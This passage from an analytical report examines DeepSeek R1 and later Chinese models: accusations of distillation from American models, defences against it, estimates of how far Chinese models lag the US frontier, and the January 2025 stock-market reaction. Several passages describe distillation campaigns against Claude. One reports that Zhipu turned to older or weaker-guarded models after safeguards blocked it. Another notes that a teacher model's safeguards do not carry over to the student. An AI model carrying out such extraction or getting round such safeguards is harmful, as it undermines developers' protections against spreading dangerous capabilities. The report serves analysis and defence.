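The agencies' claim about "the core" of the strategy also fits V3 and R1 badly. R1's fine-tuning set was about 0.03% as large as the text DeepSeek used to train V3-Base. Even if all of that set had come from an American model, DeepSeek would still have had to build V3-Base.

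### How far to trust the accusers

Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American government's accusations as having no factual or legal basis. None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly by the time TechInformed covered the story.

Another defence is that everyone distils, and the accusers partly agree. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate way for companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The American agencies also recognise it as legitimate and useful in research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They object to companies covertly extracting capabilities from someone else's model without permission. Fortune (2026) questioned how clearly this differs from ordinary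 industry practice, and compared Anthropic's complaint with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Even if that comparison weakens Anthropic's right to complain, it isn't evidence about whether DeepSeek did what Anthropic alleges.

The accusers also gain from being believed. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek, and the American government regards China as a rival. In its February announcement, Anthropic used the accusation to defend export controls. It argued that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models, so people are wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls have failed. Anthropic did not say how large that part was or how it had measured it.

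The companies and government agencies making the accusation may have drawn on some of the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than if they had worked separately. Anthropic relied partly on other companies' observations. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, had promised to share the government's intelligence about distillation with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Still, Anthropic can observe traffic to its own models well, and its account names companies and gives periods and numbers that it would be embarrassing to get badly wrong. DeepSeek was probably harvesting Claude's outputs in the summer of 2026.

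Just Security goes further and concludes that China's gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". This may be true of the models of 2026, but for V3 and R1, Just Security is inferring how DeepSeek worked in 2024 from accusations made more than a year later. DeepSeek's later conduct makes it more plausible that the company would have used OpenAI's outputs if it had wanted them. But in 2024 it was trying to catch up with a model whose reasoning it could not see, in subjects where a program could mark the answers. By 2026 it wanted models that could use software tools and carry out long programming tasks, where good examples are expensive to produce and imitation saves more.

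### How much distillation can add

Experiments in which the teacher model is known give the best idea of how much a model can gain from training on another's outputs. In DeepSeek's comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, the one trained to imitate R1 scored 25.6 points higher on the 2024 AIME than the one trained with reinforcement learning. In the s1 experiment, training on 1,000 examples raised the model's score by about 23 points.

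In the same results, the student needs a good base model, and imitation alone usually leaves it somewhat short of its teacher. Ant Group's smaller model, for example, scored about three points below the larger one it had learned from. Javaheri and colleagues' finding makes the second limit less serious, since a student can continue with reinforcement learning after imitation. For a follower with its own base model and chips, distillation is therefore best seen as a head start on the last part of training.

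Anthropic reports a stronger effect from its own research, in which distillation brought significant gains in programming, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It also found that a student model could come closer to dangerous abilities in biology or computer security even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, apparently because general reasoning carries over. The teacher model's safeguards did not transfer. Anthropic published no scores with these findings, so it is hard to tell how large the effects are. If the findings hold up, a company can't keep a dangerous ability from spreading just by having its model refuse questions about it.

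Kratsios was more dismissive of distillation. He wrote in April 2026 that foreign companies relying on it were building on "fragile foundations", because American companies would get better at detecting and stopping it. That argument applies only to future distillation, since a model keeps what it has already learned after its developer loses access to the model it learned from.

### A model on sale can be learned from

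Learning from a new model can start within a day of its release, according to Anthropic's February account. Anthropic was watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new version of Claude, and it says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

A simple model helps in judging what this does to a lead. Suppose that a leader keeps a finished model private for *w* months. A follower then needs *h* months to harvest its outputs and *t* months to train on them. If the same follower would need *r* months to reach that capability without copying, its lag is

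min(*r*, *w* + *h* + *t*)

Measures against distillation lengthen *h*, and keeping a model private lengthens *w*. Both extend the lead only until *w* + *h* + *t* exceeds *r*, when developing the capability independently becomes faster than copying it. In practice followers combine copying with independent development, so the benefit of further protection would diminish more gradually.

For R1, *r* was evidently short. DeepSeek's method worked without o1's outputs, and R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, so perfect protection of o1 would probably have added little to OpenAI's lead. For the models of 2026, *r* may be longer. If Chinese companies send Claude hundreds of thousands of requests a day, despite the expense and the risk of exposure, they presumably think that working without its outputs would be slower or more expensive.

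Companies have responded by making it harder to extract training data from their models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, estimates from early evidence that new measures cut the data distillers obtained by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic is assessing its own defences, and it can count only the extraction it detects.

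Even if the estimate is right, a fall in volume doesn't translate directly into a longer lead. At the rate Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in July, collecting as many exchanges as R1 had fine-tuning examples would take about 22 hours. A 90% cut would stretch that to nine days and a 99% cut to about three months. That difference is large compared with the lag between o1 and R1, so it matters a great deal which end of Anthropic's range is correct. Either cut would hardly delay a follower that can manage with a small, well-chosen set. Collecting 1,000 examples, as many as s1 used, would take less than three hours even after a 99% cut. These calculations assume that each exchange is as useful as one of the examples in those experiments, which is generous to the distiller.

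Javaheri and colleagues doubt defences of this kind for another reason. Developers usually test a defence by measuring the student's performance straight after distillation, but a real follower would go on to use reinforcement learning. The researchers found that some defences that looked effective at first failed after this further training. They think any defence that reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately is probably ineffective, and that defences that analyse whole batches of requests may do better than those that treat each answer separately.

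One company's defences can also lead those copying its models to turn to another company's. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to learn computer-security skills from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up because of its safeguards. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American laboratory, because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. A follower needs only one good model to learn from, so the protection of all the leading models depends heavily on the least protected one. The other companies face the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, describes an effort that began in early July to extract its models' protected reasoning.

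Keeping a model off the market gives stronger protection. Anthropic found distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories against the models it offers to the general public, but it has seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not. A company that withholds a model loses the sales and protects itself only against distillation. Even if OpenAI had never sold access to o1, DeepSeek could still have learned from its announcement that the approach worked.

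A leader in AI cannot prevent followers from learning from another developer's open model. Once R1 was released, developers who wanted examples of long reasoning could get them from R1 and no longer needed an account with an American company.

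## How far behind R1 was, and how far behind its successors are

R1 was 130 days behind if it only matched o1-preview, and 46 days behind if it matched the full o1. At the time, the main evidence that it matched the full o1 was DeepSeek's own tests.

### R1 on independent tests

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark. It then predicts that the model will score

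1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases beyond that point. Epoch AI picks the values that best fit all the results it has. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) prefers this method to a simple average because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and can compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

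In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, o1-preview scores 135.3, R1 139.3 and o1 142.3. R1 was therefore probably better than o1-preview and slightly worse than o1, though the margins of error overlap in both comparisons. A straight line between the two OpenAI models' scores reaches R1's score 81 days before R1's release. R1-0528, an improved version that DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025, scores 141.8. Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal, so on this index DeepSeek took 174 days to match o1, rather than the 46 days between the releases of o1 and R1.

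The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models, also evaluated R1. Its results show that R1's abilities were very uneven, though they don't give a lag directly because CAISI did not test o1 beside it. In a table CAISI published in December 2025, R1 was 2.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but 38 points behind on software repair and 57 points behind on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Some gap was to be expected, since GPT-5 was six and a half months newer. But DeepSeek raised its own Cybench score from 16.7% to 35.5% between R1 and R1-0528, which suggests that R1's near-parity in mathematics was a poor guide to its other abilities.

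CAISI scored R1 at 25.4% on the software test SWE-bench Verified, about half the 49.2% that DeepSeek reported. CAISI has said that its results on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and the amount of text it lets a model produce, so the gap doesn't mean that DeepSeek invented its figure.

### Models a leader has not released

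OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1's release, but did not release it until 16 April 2025. A comparison of only the released models in January 2025 would therefore have placed DeepSeek almost at the frontier, even though OpenAI had already shown a stronger model.

By December 2025, no Chinese model had overtaken o3 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, was the first to do so in Epoch AI's later data, scoring 148.2 to o3's 147.3. Epoch AI had by then also raised its score for DeepSeek's V3.2 from 144.6 to 146.5. If a one-point difference counts as a tie, V3.2 matched o3 about two months before Kimi K2.5 was released.

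| Leader's date | Follower's date | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview released, 12 September 2024 | R1 released, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| o1 released, 5 December 2024 | R1 released, 20 January 2025 | 46 |
| o1 released, 5 December 2024 | R1-0528 matches o1 on Epoch AI's index, 28 May 2025 | 174 |
| o3 released, 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 passes o3 on Epoch AI's index, 27 January 2026 | 286 |
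| o3 announced, 20 December 2024 | Kimi K2.5 passes o3 on Epoch AI's index, 27 January 2026 | 403 |

The last two rows differ by 117 days because OpenAI showed the model in December but chose not to sell it until April. The version it sold may not have been identical to the one it showed, so the 403-day lag, counted from December, could be slightly too long. It is still closer to the lag that matters for safety, which starts when the leader has the capability.

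Followers hold finished models back too. DeepSeek was already using some version of R1 in December 2024. If the leader waits *h*₁ days before releasing a model and the follower waits *h*₂, then

true lag = lag between releases + *h*₁ − *h*₂

Comparing release dates therefore measures a lead accurately only when both companies wait equally long to release their models. A company's lead will seem smaller than it is if the company tests for months before a release or never offers its best model to the public.

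Outsiders seldom learn how long *h*₁ is, but Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has kept from general sale, is an exception. According to scaling01, Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but had made it available to employees by 24 February, 42 days earlier. That is a minimum, since the model might have been nearly as capable some weeks before staff began using it.

### Was R1 typical?

Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and worked out how much earlier an American model had reached the same level. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

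R1's lag was near the other end of the range. The newest leading American models it matched were those OpenAI had released on 12 September, 130 days (4.3 months) earlier. That lag was much shorter than the average, so people who treated it as normal were generalising from one of the shortest on record.

DeepSeek then fell further behind. Between R1 in January 2025 and V3.2 in December, its best score on the index rose by 5.3 points. Over roughly the same period, the best score of a released American model rose by 11.7 points, from 142.3 for o1 to 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. V3.2 scored about the same as the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so DeepSeek's lag had grown to about eight months, or seven and a half using V3.2's later, higher score. By then, OpenAI and its American rivals had had a year to improve on the new method, which was probably the advantage that Amodei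 and others expected from larger budgets.

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In October 2025 it found that the best open models had trailed by three months on average since 2023. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months. Both figures are lower than the seven-month average for Chinese models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is partly because American open models, such as Meta's Llama, helped narrow the gap in earlier years.

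The 2026 figure also depends on the choice of statistical test. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times, each time using a different random sample of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. That test is generous, since a model can pass it while scoring lower in most of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the lag grew from four months to six.

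A third way of reading the same data gives an even longer lag. The average score gap was eight points, about as much as OpenAI gained in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

Epoch AI thinks its figure probably understates the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, including some of the best models that closed laboratories have held back.

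### CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, its next large model, in April 2026. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) reported that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who answered questions of different difficulty. It gives each model *i* an ability *θ*ᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

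*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)))

This formula is close to Epoch AI's, but it applies to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and has no slope. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). It then fits one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones, and measures how far apart in time the lines are.

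GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points. The ratio of their odds is therefore

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 12.5 to 1, so it would solve the task about 93% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, GPT-5.5's odds are between about 10 to 1 and 16 to 1, which would put its success rate between 91% and 94%.

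V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. OpenAI gained the 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in about that time, so the odds of solving a given task tripled roughly every three and a half months.

DeepSeek's published results suggested a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old. To check whether it had run the model badly, CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, GPQA Diamond, and got the same result. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different benchmarks.

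| CAISI's benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 (%) | V4 Pro (%) | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 81 | 74 | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 74 | 5 |
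| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 96 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 96 | 0 |

V4 Pro trailed by an average of 35 points on the first three tests and four points on the other six. DeepSeek's report included none of those first three. A developer chooses which tests to report and has an incentive to leave out those on which its model does badly. It can also train towards a public test, deliberately or not, but not towards questions it has never seen. PortBench is private, and only a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used.

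CAISI's result is also harder to check because PortBench is private and nobody outside the agency can rerun it. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the finding as a claim based on a US government benchmark, and noted that V4 Pro's weaker results came from private tests. CAISI also has an interest in the result. When it published an earlier evaluation of R1 and two other DeepSeek models in September 2025, the Secretary of Commerce used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates".

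The weighting is open to criticism too. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and then weighted the benchmarks within each subject equally. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each and mathematics had three, so the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst counted for half of its result. CAISI ran only some of the tasks in the hacking test and estimated the results for the rest. It also allowed every model the same amount of text, although V4 Pro's text is far cheaper than its American rivals', so a user with a fixed budget could let it try for much longer.

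CAISI responds to the charge that it chose its benchmarks selectively by saying that it committed to the whole set in advance. This rules out picking tests based on V4 Pro's results, but it doesn't make the set neutral, because CAISI had known since its September evaluation that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind in software engineering and hacking. However, a lead in these subjects has serious consequences, so it would be odd to leave them out.

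Most other estimates put V4 Pro two to eight months behind. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that the model's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that it trailed the frontier by about three to six months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested only hacking. V4 Pro matched a five-month-old Claude model on short tasks, but in a long attack on a simulated network it did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that had not been at the frontier even when new.

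That same month, Kyle Chan had told a congressional committee that the best Chinese models lagged "by several months or more". Three fellows assessed V4 in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, and one of them, Chris McGuire, took the release as a sign that the American lead was holding.

### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1

The gap seemed to narrow on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. K3 ranked third in the world for model intelligence that month, according to the Associated Press's *China closes the technology gap with the U.S* (2026). The ranking came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into its own index. Only Anthropic's Fable 5, which was 37 days old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was seven days old, ranked higher. Moonshot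 also published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

scaling01 estimated K3's lag on two indices. On Artificial Analysis' index it was 1.2 to 1.6 months, depending on whether one counts from the American model just above K3 or the one just below it. On Epoch AI's it was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The second estimate rests on a provisional score that scaling01 calculated from early results, before Epoch AI had published one.

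The choice of tests again explains much of the difference. According to scaling01, short programming problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index. Moonshot's own list had 24 tests of agents or image understanding, and none of hacking, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored lower than a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

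K3 was much further behind the frontier at hacking than its overall rank suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models received 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and had to turn each into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 did so in none.

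The two institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models had completed it in six or seven. A single success still matters when anyone can download the model and run it as often as they like, although the simulated network had no defenders. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could get each one to do.

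K3 was nonetheless a clear advance on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu had released in June. UK AISI had found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But UK AISI warned that this narrowing did not indicate how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded.

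Those jumps make it important to distinguish two lags, as scaling01 does. The backward lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward lag is how long the follower will take to reach where the leader is now. All the estimates for K3 above are backward lags, and Mythos Preview doesn't affect them because K3 is nowhere near its level. To estimate the forward lag, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models on Epoch AI's index, which would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Trends for Moonshot and Zhipu alone gave a little under nine months. These are extrapolations, and scaling01 had to convert Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's own version of the index. But a careful leader needs to know the forward lag, which here is about twice the backward one.

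DeepSeek's next notable release was V4.1 Flash, in September 2026. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence then put the score gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 3%, the smallest it had recorded, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The gap had been 9% in May and, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), 6% in June. Flash models are DeepSeek's smaller ones, and a good average score for one may hide weakness on difficult tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the previous Flash model, V4 Flash, matched V4 Pro on several agent tests but trailed it on the hardest tasks.

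### How a 3% gap can mean many months

Like Bloomberg Intelligence, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual review of the field, found a small gap. According to China Daily, it put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and said the gap had "effectively closed". CAISI published its estimate of eight months only weeks later. The two estimates can both be right, because they measure different things.

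One reason is that scores bunch together at the top of an easy test. CAISI's formula gives GPT-5.5 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds on every task, but the resulting difference in success rates depends on how hard the task is:

| V4 Pro's chance of success (%) | GPT-5.5's chance of success (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 99.8 | 3 |
| 90 | 99 | 9 |
| 50 | 93 | 43 |
| 10 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 |

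V4 Pro trails the same model by under three points on a test it has nearly mastered and by 43 points on one where it solves half the tasks. A leaderboard made up mostly of older, easier tests will therefore show nearly equal scores long before a follower has caught up on hard ones.

Scores also rise more slowly once models have nearly mastered a test. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 scored 86.9% in CAISI's tests and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, a gain of about one point a month. V4 Pro was six points behind GPT-5.5, which at that pace is a lag of between five and six months.

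Percentages can also mislead when the score is a rating rather than a share of tasks solved. Epoch AI's index, for example, has an arbitrary zero point. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on it in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, so K2.6 was 4% behind. K2.6 was also still slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. If Epoch AI added 1,000 to every score, K2.6 would be 0.6% behind GPT-5.5, but the gap in months would not change. The same problem affects ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. By July 2026, Chinese models had reached the top five there, but none had taken and held first place, according to State of AI.

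China Daily doesn't explain how Stanford or Bloomberg Intelligence calculated their percentages, so it is hard to tell how much each of these effects contributes. The fall from 15% to 3% during 2026 is better evidence than the 3% itself, because if the method stayed the same, Chinese models did gain on American ones on those tests. But the lag didn't necessarily shrink to a fifth of what it was, particularly if the scores were approaching their ceiling.

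### Estimates from late 2026

| Follower | Basis of the estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | Epoch AI's index, from the last OpenAI models it had matched | 4.3 |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks, as read by CAISI | about 2 |
| V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own judgement | 3 to 6 |
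| V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's benchmarks | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis' index, by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Most of the broader measurements fall between four and eight months. The estimates below three months rely on benchmarks the developer chose or on an index dominated by a few kinds of task.

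Newer figures are harder to assess. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from September 2026, cites a Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI gave the same figure in May, so Mozilla's may not be a separate measurement. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily in October that the gap had shrunk from two or three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough to two or three months. That is an expert's impression rather than a calculation, and his earlier figure is longer than any gap Epoch AI measured.

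Ahmed (2026) gives the longest recent figure in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published on 27 November, and warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as American restrictions tighten and companies crack down on distillation. This is an upper limit on what might happen, so it doesn't contradict Mozilla's figure of four months.

A measured lag also depends on what the leaders are doing while the followers catch up. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 1 December 2026) argues that it is more useful to ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The writers divide Chinese capabilities into those that rest on China's own chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models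 in research. If American companies paused, Chinese companies could still draw on their own resources, but what they gained from the United States would depend partly on whether there was anything new to copy. The writers single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and because American companies could do something about it.

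## How markets and users responded

Most people first heard of R1 because of the fall in the stock market. Reuters reported that Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, more than double the previous one-day record, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and an index of chip companies fell 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020.

| Company | Business | Change on 27 January 2025 (%) |
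|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data centre equipment | −29.9 |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3 |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | −21.5 |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −20.8 |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1 |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4 |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0 |
| Oracle | Data centres and software | −13.8 |
| Alphabet | Google, including its AI models | −4.2 |
| Microsoft | Software, and a stake in OpenAI | −2.1 |

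Chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI together lost more than $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025). AP's *Tech stocks tank as Chinese competitor threatens to upend the AI frenzy* (2025) reported that most American shares nevertheless rose that day, and the Dow Jones index gained 0.7%. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, found a similar split within the power industry, where shares in regulated utilities such as Duke and Southern rose while those in electricity companies that had been counting on data centres fell sharply. Good (2025), writing for S&P Global, noted that hopes for data centres had driven up those producers' shares during 2024.

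Investors sold shares in companies that profit from building data centres. Shares in companies that owned leading AI models did much better, and Meta's rose. If investors had mainly feared that American models had lost their lead, the model owners would probably have fallen further than the data centre companies, although OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares.

### Why the fall came a week late

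The important facts were already public by 27 January. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier and R1 a week earlier. American markets were closed on the day of R1's release but open for the rest of that week. AI shares rose sharply that Wednesday, after President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. Anyone who had read DeepSeek's papers could have sold at a higher price that day than on Monday 27 January.

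R1 helps to explain why investors had ignored V3's cost in December, since a cheap rival to o1 is a bigger threat than a cheap chatbot. It can't explain why they took another week to react, but attention to DeepSeek grew during that week. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) reports that American Google searches for DeepSeek climbed from R1's release date to a peak on 28 January, and that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on Sunday 26 January. That Sunday, the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment".

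Researchers have had to account for this delay. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists R1's release and its "market recognition" as separate events. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), which models how discussion of R1 spread, also dates the event to 27 January.

### Fewer chips, or more?

Brian Jacobsen, an economist at a wealth management firm, told Reuters that a cheaper way of making AI could mean "less demand for chips", power stations and large data centres. By this reasoning, if a model as good as o1 needs a tenth of the computing, the world has planned far too many data centres.

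The opposing argument is named after William Stanley Jevons, an economist who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper power had found so many new uses that total consumption rose. Whether the same happens with AI depends on how strongly people respond to price. Suppose that each task comes to need *k* times less computing, that the price falls in proportion, and that use then grows by a factor of *k*^*ε*. The number *ε* is the price elasticity of demand. The total amount of computing needed changes by a factor of

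*k*^*ε* / *k* = *k*^(*ε* − 1)

If AI becomes ten times cheaper and the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, is 0.5, people use 3.2 times as much of it and need 32% as many chips. If *ε* is 1.5, they use 32 times as much and need 3.2 times as many chips. The arguments that cheaper AI lowers or raises demand for chips are both sound, but they rest on different assumptions about whether *ε* is below or above 1.

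*State of AI* (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. It found that overall demand responded little to price, because many customers kept paying for expensive models that they thought were better. But some very cheap, fast models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose sharply. Neither pattern settles the value of *ε* for the whole industry. Expensive models are usually better, so comparing them with cheap ones doesn't show how demand would change if all models became cheaper at once.

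### What event studies found

An event study tries to separate the effect of a piece of news from the market's ordinary movements. The researcher first estimates how each share usually moves with the market and a few other factors. The difference between the actual return and the return this model predicts is called the abnormal return, and adding it up over the days of the event gives

CAR = Σ (actual return − predicted return)

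where CAR stands for cumulative abnormal return.

Zhao applied this to American companies over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January 2025, leaving AI developers and their hardware suppliers out of the main sample. Companies that had mentioned generative AI in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls, 733 likely users of AI, did 1.2% better than companies that hadn't. That is a gain of roughly $200 billion, a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. The advantage did not reverse over the following month. It was larger for companies short of money and for those with secrets to protect, which fits the idea that they valued a cheap model they could run on their own machines.

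The abnormal return for AI developers and hardware suppliers was −4.6%. This is an average over a broad group that includes Apple, Tesla and every company classed under computers or electronic equipment, so it is a poor guide to how Nvidia's shares did. The window also includes the Stargate rally and a rebound on 28 January, both of which probably made the suppliers' loss look smaller. Zhao acknowledges that a burst of excitement about AI could explain the share prices on their own, and points to what companies did next. Companies that had talked about AI before were more likely to discuss adopting DeepSeek or other open models, and to use DeepSeek in code they published.

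A smaller event study, *Silicon Disruption* (2025), also found a significant fall in American semiconductor shares. Markets usually reacted differently to new models. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, companies whose shares tend to move with AI did better than others around 29 release dates.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined how bond yields and share prices moved around 47 model releases, including R1's. Over the 15 trading days before and after a typical closed release, long-term US government bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points, while around a typical open-weight release they rose by about as much. This could mean that investors expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently, but Björkegren lists several other explanations and found the share-price results too noisy to rely on. On 27 January, yields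 fell as investors sold technology shares and bought bonds for safety.

### What happened to demand for chips

Chip shares rallied on the Tuesday, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*. Nvidia closed about 9% higher, but still about 10% below the previous Friday's price. The company had been worth about $3.5 trillion just before the fall. A year later it was worth nearly $5 trillion, according to the financial site Fintool (2026).

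Nvidia's revenue also rose, from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (InternetUA, 2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that American technology shares had recovered soon after the January fall, once OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced new investments worth many billions. Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much on computing in the third quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2023. DeepSeek, whose low spending had started the panic, increased its own monthly spending on servers and chips 16-fold in 2026.

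Anyone who sold on 27 January because they expected chip sales to shrink within two years was wrong. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, calls the outcome the Jevons paradox in practice, which would mean that greater efficiency caused the growth in sales. That is plausible, but the sales figures alone can't establish it. Models also became far more capable over those 18 months, and companies might have bought as many chips, or more, if AI had stayed expensive.

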